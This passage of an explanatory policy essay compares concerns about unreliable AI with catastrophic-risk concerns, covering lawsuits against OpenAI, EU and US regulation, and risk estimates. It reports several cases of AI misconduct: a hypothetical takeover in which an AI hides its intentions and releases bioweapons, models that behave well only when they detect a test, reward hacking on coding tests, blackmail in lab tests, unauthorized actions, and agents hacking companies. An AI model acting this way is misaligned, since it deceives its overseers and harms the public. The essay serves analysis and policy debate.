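The EU's new Product Liability Directive serves part of the same purpose. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects even if they weren't careless. Companies can't avoid this liability by contract. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity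 makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

This would help the family of the sepsis patient. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not the destruction of business data or purely financial losses like a missed discount. A product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a wrong answer isn't automatically a defect, and a developer could reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The preamble also says that information isn't a product, so courts may have to decide whether bad medical advice is a fault in the software or just information.

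### The states' suits against OpenAI

In the United States, much of the pressure comes from state attorneys general. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, eight more states followed on 14 October, and California sued in November. The suits cover several kinds of harm, only some of which involve error.

| Allegation | Made by | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice | Iowa | Error |
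| It encourages paranoia | Iowa | Error and emotional harm |
| It coaches people to commit suicide | Iowa | Mainly emotional harm |
| It discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents | Arizona | Emotional harm |
| OpenAI marketed it while concealing serious risks | Florida | Misleading users |
| OpenAI made deceptive safety claims and its models could endanger the public | California | Misleading users, and dangerous models |

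*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's and Arizona's allegations. PBS NewsHour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports Florida's, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports California's. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

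The states come closest to the critics' argument when they allege that OpenAI misled users, because they are accusing it of causing overtrust. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. State consumer protection laws also let a state act against misleading claims without waiting for an injured customer to sue, which avoids one weakness of ordinary liability.

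A few private suits are more directly about error. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes one that accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. To win damages for bad advice, a patient would normally have to show what ChatGPT said and that following it caused the injury. Saved conversations make it easier to show what ChatGPT said than what a friend said.

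The suits could cost OpenAI more than its insurance covers. Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over harm to children on its social networks, and OpenAI's insurance for new AI risks reportedly covers up to $300 million. But a large payment would improve reliability only if it were for errors. If the states win mainly on emotional harm, OpenAI might respond with stricter age checks and more breaks for teenagers, and ChatGPT could still give wrong advice to an adult with chest pain.

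## Whether unreliable AI and superintelligence are rival or complementary worries

In its suit against OpenAI, California accuses the company of misleading users about safety and of building models that could endanger the public. People often present the worries behind these accusations as rivals. They could be rivals because they rest on predictions that can't both be true, because they compete for the same attention and money, or because a remedy for one makes the other worse.

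### Whether an erratic system could take over

Scenarios in which AI takes over usually require the AI to be very reliable. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes one from "AI 2027", a forecast from April 2025. In it, a superintelligent AI hides its intentions until people think it is safe. It then releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. One faulty batch or intercepted order could expose the plan.

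Suppose a plan to defeat humanity takes 500 steps and any mistake exposes it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed less than 1% of the time. On this argument, AI that is too unreliable to run a hospital ward is also too unreliable to carry out such a plan, so anyone who accepts the critics' case that AI is unreliable has less reason to fear superintelligence.

The argument works fairly well for present systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. But if each step were 99.9% reliable, the same plan would succeed 61% of the time. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, so their current unreliability is reassuring only for now.

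A system can also be both brilliant and erratic, and it may get many tries. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts will succeed. This assumes that people learn nothing from the failures, but they might shut the system down after the first. How much an AI's unreliability protects people therefore depends on whether they notice its failed attempts and respond.

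Greater ability also makes each failure more harmful, even without a takeover. For example, a system must be able to design viruses before it can cause an epidemic by designing the wrong one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on how AI could lead to human extinction, argued that AI could become an existential risk without reaching human level, let alone superintelligence.

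The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a prediction that does conflict with the worry about superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that AI companies are many key innovations away from it. He may be right that larger language models won't be enough, but he gives little evidence for his confidence, and AI has recently solved problems that many experts expected to stay open for decades. He still thinks the pursuit is harmful, because people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way.

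### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking existential risk seriously. The House of Lords also said that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

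Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much impact they would have.

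The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and job losses, compared with the control group. If the headlines had distracted people from these harms, the numbers should be negative.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
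|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 was clearly different from zero after the researchers allowed for the number of tests they ran. The −0.42 came close, but the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

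This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget present harms. But a person can rate every danger nine out of ten, while a parliamentary committee with ten hearing days has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

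Talk of extinction could also increase the total time spent on AI. If it persuades a committee to spend 15 days on AI instead of ten, and four of those days go to extinction, present harms could get the other 11, which is more than before.

Marcus now makes a different complaint, that a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful because investors respond to each warning with billions more. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and faster development then increased the fear. To support his explanation, Marcus would have to show that investment followed the warnings more closely than it followed new products. His view has also shifted since March 2023, when he wrote that the choice between present and future risks was "not an either/or situation" and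 that criticizing people for worrying about the wrong ones helped nobody.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care. If so, warnings about all-powerful machines might also lead people to trust AI too much. Researchers could test this by having people read such a warning, then measuring how often they accept wrong advice from a chatbot.

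People who warn about catastrophic AI risk may benefit from discussing present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't led to lasting public mobilization, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

Experts' concerns are spread across many risks rather than split between unreliable AI and superintelligence. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 as a concern but 20th for severity. The low severity ranking counts somewhat against the claim that overtrust is the main danger, although many small accidents can together do more harm than one severe accident.

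### When a remedy for one worry makes the other worse

Many remedies help with both worries. A login that can't delete live data limits the damage whether an agent has misread its instructions or is working against them. The two worries conflict most clearly over making AI better at long tasks. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right instead of 99% is far more likely to finish a 500-step engineering job. But a hostile agent with the same improvement is also far more likely to complete a 500-step plan in secret, without making the mistakes that would warn people.

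People also tend to delegate more to AI as it becomes more reliable. Suppose a bank's AI agent makes a mistake in one payment in 1,000, so it only drafts payments and a clerk sends them. An upgrade cuts the rate to one in 100,000, and the bank lets the new version send payments without a clerk. Fewer customers may now lose money through mistakes, but the worst possible outcome is worse, because a criminal who hijacks the agent can empty accounts, and so can the agent itself if its training has left it with aims nobody intended.

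AI is still worth making more reliable, because unreliable AI leaves patients with worse diagnoses and customers with more failed payments. A bank could adopt a more reliable system and still require a person to approve any payment above $10,000. It would need separate evidence about hijacking and misconduct before removing that limit, because a low error rate on ordinary payments is weak evidence about either risk.

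People with rival predictions can support the same restraint. Newport wants outside intervention in the AI companies even though he thinks they can't build superintelligence. Marcus wants a pause until AI is reliable and trustworthy, but no permanent ban on AI or superintelligence. People who agree on restrictions might disagree about when to lift them. Newport seems to want companies to stop pursuing superintelligence and make useful products, while many catastrophic-risk advocates would want proof that people could control a superintelligence.

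### Marcus's p(doom) and p(dystopia)

People in this debate often state their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe for humanity. Marcus's has usually been low. In an interview reported by the Taipei Times (2023), he said he was not "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now". In July 2025 he raised his estimate to "maybe 3%" in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. He noted that Elon Musk's company xAI had been unable to stop its chatbot, Grok, from praising Hitler, and that Musk planned to build billions of robots. He feared what a powerful, reckless person could do with poorly controlled AI, even if the AI was not very smart. By September 2026 he was saying his p(doom) was low but his "p(dystopia)" was high.

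He doubts that AI will cause human extinction mainly because he thinks people would fight back and are too resourceful, too genetically diverse and too spread out for machines to kill them all. This argument would apply even if the machines were perfectly reliable, so a reader can accept it and still think that AI will become very dependable.

The published estimates may conflict less than they seem to, because some are for extinction and others are for catastrophe. Axios reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives a 10% to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", which could include disasters that most people survive. Someone could consistently give 3% to extinction and 25% to catastrophe. Other estimates clearly do conflict with 3%. Pinker reports that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer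 whose own range is 10% to 20%, says anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

The idea of p(dystopia) brings Marcus close to people who warn of catastrophic risk, but the idea covers much more than the case against unreliable AI. His examples include pathogens designed with AI, wars started by AI-generated disinformation, and hacks that destroy infrastructure. In most of these, someone uses AI to do harm and it works as they intended.

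### Catastrophes that build up gradually

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to connect present harms with existential risk. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, like a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already suggested that existing AI could increase existential risk from other sources.

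In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, AI-made propaganda has destroyed public trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can break into almost any household device. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, distrustful citizens riot, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society that hadn't been weakened before the attack might have survived it.

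In this story, minor faults in AI systems get worse during the crisis and spread to health care and communications, but deliberate attacks, surveillance and unemployment cause most of the damage. The idea of accumulative risk is therefore broader than the reliability critics' argument.

In a short story published online, companies replace architects and other professionals with mediocre AI, and the few remaining experts struggle to fix its errors. An AI-built warning system then mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war. The story's author considers this very unlikely, but more plausible than an AI takeover. AI would only have to be good enough to fool people, and it could be entirely well-meaning. The danger could persist as AI improved if people's confidence in it grew faster than its abilities.

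One objection to accumulative risk is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which spread quickly from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Most economies recovered within a few years, though, so the pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent.

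Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. This answer is reasonable, but until someone specifies how much damage society can absorb, almost any series of bad events could seem to confirm the theory.

Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risk calls for central control of advanced AI, much as treaties limit nuclear weapons. Accumulative risk would need many separate bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. A government could have both systems, though they would compete for money and skilled staff.

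### Whether misalignment is a kind of unreliability

Some safety researchers measure misalignment and ordinary mistakes on the same scale, as departures from what people intended. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a system's average result is from the target, and variance is how much its results scatter around their average. Suppose two systems control a vaccine fridge that should stay at 5°C. One always sets it to 8°C, and the other sets it to 2°C half the time and 8°C the other half. Both have a mean squared error of 9, which comes entirely from bias in the first system and entirely from variance in the second. Averaging many settings from the second system gives nearly the right temperature, while averaging the first system's settings still gives 8°C.

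Hägele and colleagues had models answer science questions, fix software and respond to questions about safety, usually repeating each task at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that future AI may cause "industrial accidents" more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal.

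This supports the reliability critics, but a larger share of variance doesn't mean more random mistakes. If bias and variance each account for 50 units of error, and improvements reduce bias to 5 and variance to 15, the share from variance rises from 50% to 75% even though there is much less variance.

The measure can also make a planned attack look random. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in one run out of five and behaves well in the others. If an attack scores 1 and good behavior scores 0, the average is 0.2, so bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16. Variance then makes up 80% of the error, even if the model plans each attack carefully. The figure would be almost the same for Claude Mythos 5, which took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 test runs.

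Hägele and colleagues studied tasks with clear targets and think their results may not apply where training rewards the wrong thing, as when a coding model earns points for passing tests and learns to cheat on them. They worry that in such cases a consistent wrong aim would come to cause most failures as other errors shrink.

Both kinds of failure make a system "unreliable" in the sense that people can't depend on it, but evidence of one kind can mislead when it is used to draw conclusions about the other. Marcus (2025), in *LLMs*, discusses a chatbot that pretended to have read a writer's work, a model that helped with biological weapons despite instructions not to, and models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests. Marcus presents all of them as evidence that developers can't control their models, but the failures need different remedies. The table applies the distinction to an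 agent that does a company's bookkeeping.

| What the agent does | What would probably help | What probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Uses last year's tax rate | Access to the current rates | Telling it to be honest |
| Emails a client after being told not to | Removing its access to email | Teaching it more about tax |
| Changes a log to hide a missed payment | Logs it can't edit, and surprise checks | Better scores on tests it can recognize |

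Deception is the hardest problem to fix because it can make test results misleading. An agent that doesn't know the tax rate will get the question wrong in a test as well as at work, but one that hides its failures might behave perfectly whenever it detects a test. A better score could then mean either that the agent has improved or that it has learned to recognize tests.

Marcus says language models don't really lie, because they have no intentions. The company can choose a remedy without deciding whether he is right. If the agent's false reports are equally common whether or not anyone will check them, they are probably ordinary errors. If they are more common when nobody will check them, the company should treat them as deception.

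The ambiguity of "unreliable" can also make the critics' position inconsistent. A critic might call AI "too unreliable" to take over, because a clumsy machine is less able to carry out a secret plan, and then count its deceptive behavior as further proof of unreliability. But a deceptive machine is more likely to try such a plan, so its deceptiveness is a reason to worry more about a takeover.

### Evidence that would favor each side

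The reliability critics' view would gain support if the worst accidents still came from scattered mistakes that people had trusted, even as AI became more capable. It would also gain support if misconduct mostly disappeared once developers corrected misleading prompts and gave models the right information.

Misconduct by AI models would support the case for catastrophic risk if it served the same purpose in many different situations, continued after developers had cleared up every misunderstanding, and grew more common or better hidden in more capable models. A model that completed a long harmful plan undetected in a realistic test would be especially strong evidence, because it would counter the argument that AI is too clumsy to take over.

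The theory of accumulative risk predicts that societies will recover more slowly from each AI-related disruption than from the last. If power companies, markets and courts instead recover faster as they gain experience, the theory will look weaker.

Researchers could test whether concern about extinction distracts from AI's present harms by counting the hearings, research grants and regulators' staff hours devoted to those harms before and after extinction became a prominent topic. They would need to compare countries where the topic became prominent at different times, because the release of ChatGPT drew attention to every AI risk at once.

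Both camps could cite some of the same incidents as evidence. If an agent wiped a utility's billing system, critics would probably see an error, while catastrophic-risk advocates would probably see a loss of control. A record of the agent's actions could show whether it had misidentified the live system as a test copy or had correctly identified it before deleting it.

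## What reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates ask governments to do

Reliability critics mostly want rules that apply when an organisation uses AI in a critical role, however simple the AI is. For example, a hospital would need evidence before it let a chatbot tell patients how much medicine to take. Catastrophic-risk advocates mostly want rules that apply when a model becomes powerful enough, whatever anyone uses it for. A company would have duties as soon as it trained a very powerful model, even if it never sold the model.

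### Rules for critical uses

In March 2026 HFES urged Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications, including defence, aviation, healthcare, power systems and transport, unless it passes a demanding set of tests. The AI would need protection against cyberattacks and would have to work accurately where people use it. Its overseers would have to be able to see what it was doing, how well, and what it would do next. The tests would also cover the people using the AI. If a hospital's chatbot got one dose in 200 wrong, staff would have to be able to notice and correct the mistake.

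The proposal addresses automation bias directly, but it names no agency to run the tests and sets no acceptable error rate. Read literally, it would cover a program that reminds patients about appointments. It also calls for AI systems that can indicate to their overseers how well they can handle upcoming situations, which language models still do badly. A strict regulator might therefore bar language models from most of these fields for now.

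The New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, asks for research and no bans. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, proposes a "safety-critical standard", under which a system's answers must be accurate for the job and the same input must always produce the same answer. He doubts that machine learning alone can meet this standard. He wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules and symbols.

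Carchidi also wants officials to consider "Autonomy Readiness Levels" for AI that acts on its own. He bases the idea on the Pentagon's nine-step scale for new technology. Steps 1 to 3 cover basic research, steps 4 to 6 cover testing in increasingly realistic conditions, and steps 7 to 9 cover trials and use in the field. Cummings argues that generative AI largely skipped the middle steps.

This plan could produce better ways to measure reliability, but a hospital could keep using an untested chatbot while the researchers worked. Carchidi accepts that the hybrid systems might also fail. He argues that the sum is still a cheap hedge because it is small compared with private spending on machine learning.

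### Marcus's path from an agency to a boycott

Marcus's demands have changed the most. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, he called for a federal agency to review AI systems before release, monitor them afterwards and recall faulty ones. He compared the review to the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*. In 2024, GeekWire reported that he wanted such approval for any new form of AI with "considerable risks".

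The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a company tests a drug for a particular illness at a particular dose, while people can ask a chatbot about anything. An agency could test a chatbot on heart attacks and still know little about its advice on pregnancy. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws lessons from the FDA for checking AI before release and describes challenges for the approach.

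On 3 September 2026 Marcus opposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) argues that a permanent ban by the United States alone would leave the country behind. He also thinks the bill underestimates how hard it is to measure AI's abilities and neglects current risks. He would accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, and still wants an agency.

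Six days later Marcus called for a public boycott of generative AI. He wrote that he had lost faith in the government because nothing substantial had come to a vote since his testimony. He wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people can't trust to follow instructions, and to stop giving it internet access.

A boycott doesn't need the government's help, but if the people who stop using chatbots are the ones who already doubted their answers, the remaining users will be more trusting on average. A boycott would help more if it cost AI companies enough money to make them improve their products.

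Marcus has also moved closer to the catastrophic-risk advocates. In his essay on the Sanders–Casar bill, he praised wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk. It would let companies keep developing narrow tools and systems well below the leading ones in capability. They could build more capable systems only after convincing an independent authority that they could control those systems. Aguirre's rule depends on what a model can do, whereas HFES's depends on where people use it.

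### Rules for powerful models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. If their yearly revenue is above $500 million, developers of these models must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident counts only if it results from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

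New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and resembles California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. Both laws require developers to disclose how they handle risks, but not to prove that a model is safe.

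The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much stricter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signers include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how to tell that a system was approaching superintelligence.

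According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested defining the limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that gives each correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10.

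Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity fails to capture much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Reliability critics could add that a limit on the most capable models would do nothing about the errors of less capable systems.

| Proposal | What triggers the rule | Who must prove what | Who enforces it | What it bans |
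|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFES | Use in a critical field | Someone, not named, shows that the AI works and people can oversee it | No agency named | Critical uses that fail the tests |
| Marcus, 2023 | Release of a new system | The developer shows that it is safe | A new federal agency | Wide release before a safety review |
| Marcus, 2026 | Capability above today's leading systems | The developer shows that people can control it | An independent authority | Building it before then |
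| Carchidi | Use where failure could injure people | Researchers work out how to show reliability | Agencies that fund research | Nothing |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Training above a set amount of computing | Large developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risk | State attorneys general | False or missing disclosures |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and the public supports it | Not stated | Superintelligence until then |
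| OpenAI's leaders | Ability above an agreed limit | The company shows adequate safeguards | AI companies, by agreement | Passing the limit without safeguards |

### What each set of rules would miss

Suppose a hospital group uses a chatbot, built on a small model, to write instructions for 60,000 patients a year. It doubles the dose of a blood thinner in one of every 2,000 cases, so 30 patients a year get dangerous instructions. HFES's rule would apply, and testing might reveal the error and show whether nurses catch it.

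SB 53 wouldn't apply, because the model is too small. A larger model would make little difference, because the 30 errors would be separate incidents and bad medical advice isn't one of the causes that the law lists. The *Statement on Superintelligence* and the limits proposed by OpenAI's leaders don't apply to the chatbot either.

An AI company could train a very powerful model and use it only to write the company's own software. If the model broke into another company's network while doing that work, HFES's rule would probably not cover it, because nobody would be using the model in a hospital, aircraft or power station. It is also unclear whether the rule would have covered the UK AI Security Institute's test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project.

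SB 53 would require a large developer to assess such risks beforehand, but wouldn't stop it from training or using the model. The company might not even have to report the break-in, since the law requires reports of most losses of control only if they injure or kill someone. The stricter proposals could stop the company, but only if its model exceeded their limits.

Both sets of rules could also fail to protect a person at home who asks an ordinary chatbot about chest pain. No hospital has put the chatbot in a critical role, and its developer can say it isn't a medical product. But far more people get health advice this way than from any hospital's chatbot. An agency that reviewed chatbots before release, as Marcus proposed in 2023, could at least require tests on the most common medical questions.

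### Where the EU AI Act stands after the delays

The EU's AI Act combines both approaches. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses but left their content largely intact. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties on risk management, data and human oversight are unchanged for the eight categories of standalone high-risk systems.

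| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | In force |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | In force |
| Standalone high-risk systems, for example in hiring or policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The EU can already enforce rules on the makers of powerful models, while the rules that reliability critics care most about are still a year or more away.

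A program that sorts emergency patients by urgency counts as a standalone high-risk system, so its maker has until December 2027 to comply. Diagnostic software that qualifies as a medical device would generally fall under the 2028 date. A general chatbot that a patient consults at home usually falls into neither group. But according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a hospital that turned that chatbot into a triage tool would take on the duties of a maker. The Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military purposes, so even the full rules wouldn't have covered a system like Maven.

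The delay has disappointed both people who think the Act is too demanding and those who want it to apply sooner. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The EU did lighten some duties for smaller organisations. It also extended the bans on harmful uses, including to sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Those bans concern deliberate misuse, so they don't address errors that people trust.

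### Who joined the letters and the lawsuit

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute warned about loss of control, but also asked developers to make existing systems more accurate, robust and trustworthy. A reliability critic could support the letter for that second request alone. Marcus signed it, although he said at the time that superintelligence wasn't his immediate concern.

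Other reliability critics opposed the letter. Narayanan and Kapoor called it misleading and said it ignored real harms, including overreliance on inaccurate tools. The list of names is an imperfect guide to people's views. It initially included some people who hadn't signed, such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Elon Musk did sign, although he had founded an AI company, xAI, that month. None of the leading companies announced a pause.

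The September 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Marcus posted the call in his newsletter the day it appeared, which suggests he supported it but doesn't establish that he signed it.

Its suggested red lines include giving AI control of nuclear weapons, which would worry both camps, and AI that copies itself without permission, which mainly concerns catastrophic-risk advocates. People can agree on such a list more easily than on one explanation of the danger. But governments haven't reached an agreement, and the deadline is less than four weeks away.

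On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, describes them as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems.

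The suit is closer to the case for catastrophic risk than to the case against unreliable AI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- AI systems that improve themselves.
- The development of human-level AI or superintelligence.
- The release of systems that pose catastrophic risks.
- The release of systems that hack other people's computers.
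- The release of systems that can escape their developers' control.

None of these is a false answer that someone believed. A Public Citizen message reposted by Sommer (2026) mentions agents that hacked companies and filed a false police report, and says the pause should last until enforceable safety standards exist. Reliability critics could support that goal, though none of those discussed here is a plaintiff.

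As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the groups' claims, but legal pressure may already have had some effect. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it then paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

The AI companies face a separate suit alleging that they illegally agreed to slow AI development. If a court accepts that claim, limits like those OpenAI's leaders propose may require legislation, because competitors generally can't agree to hold back a product.

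### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The two camps came closest to each other when they defended the AI company Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. According to reports that Marcus cited on 25 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded full access by that Friday afternoon. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of defence work.

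Marcus backed Anthropic because he thought generative AI was far too unreliable for life-and-death decisions. HFES agreed that AI wasn't suitable for autonomous operations and said the punishment suggested "a reckless disregard" for safety. People who fear that AI will escape human control had a separate reason to keep it from operating weapons alone.

They supported a restriction on certain uses, but that didn't mean they trusted the company. By September Marcus wanted people to boycott generative AI, which includes Claude. The surveillance restriction also has little to do with reliability, since a system that tracked every citizen without error could be more dangerous than one that made mistakes.

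Anthropic's conditions would still have allowed many of the uses that worry the critics. The strike on the school in Minab came the day after Hegseth's deadline. A person probably approved it, in which case a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't have prevented it. Cummings's proposed ban on generative AI in any form of weapon control would go further than Anthropic's conditions.

Courts have ruled differently on two designations of Anthropic, made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked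 the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon doesn't settle whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough for weapons. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could buy a model from a company that sets no conditions, so a lasting limit on autonomous weapons would have to come from Congress.

### Cost, delay and oversight on paper

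The European Commission estimates that complying with the AI Act costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). A company that sells one program to 100 hospitals could recover this by charging each about €240 to €400, while a hospital that built a program for a single ward would have to pay the full amount itself. Such rules therefore favor large suppliers, even where a hospital's own program suits its patients better.

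Licensing raises a similar worry, because a company that can afford a licence may benefit if smaller rivals can't. Altman also asked for licensing at the 2023 hearing. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* objected that it would slow innovation without really reducing the risks.
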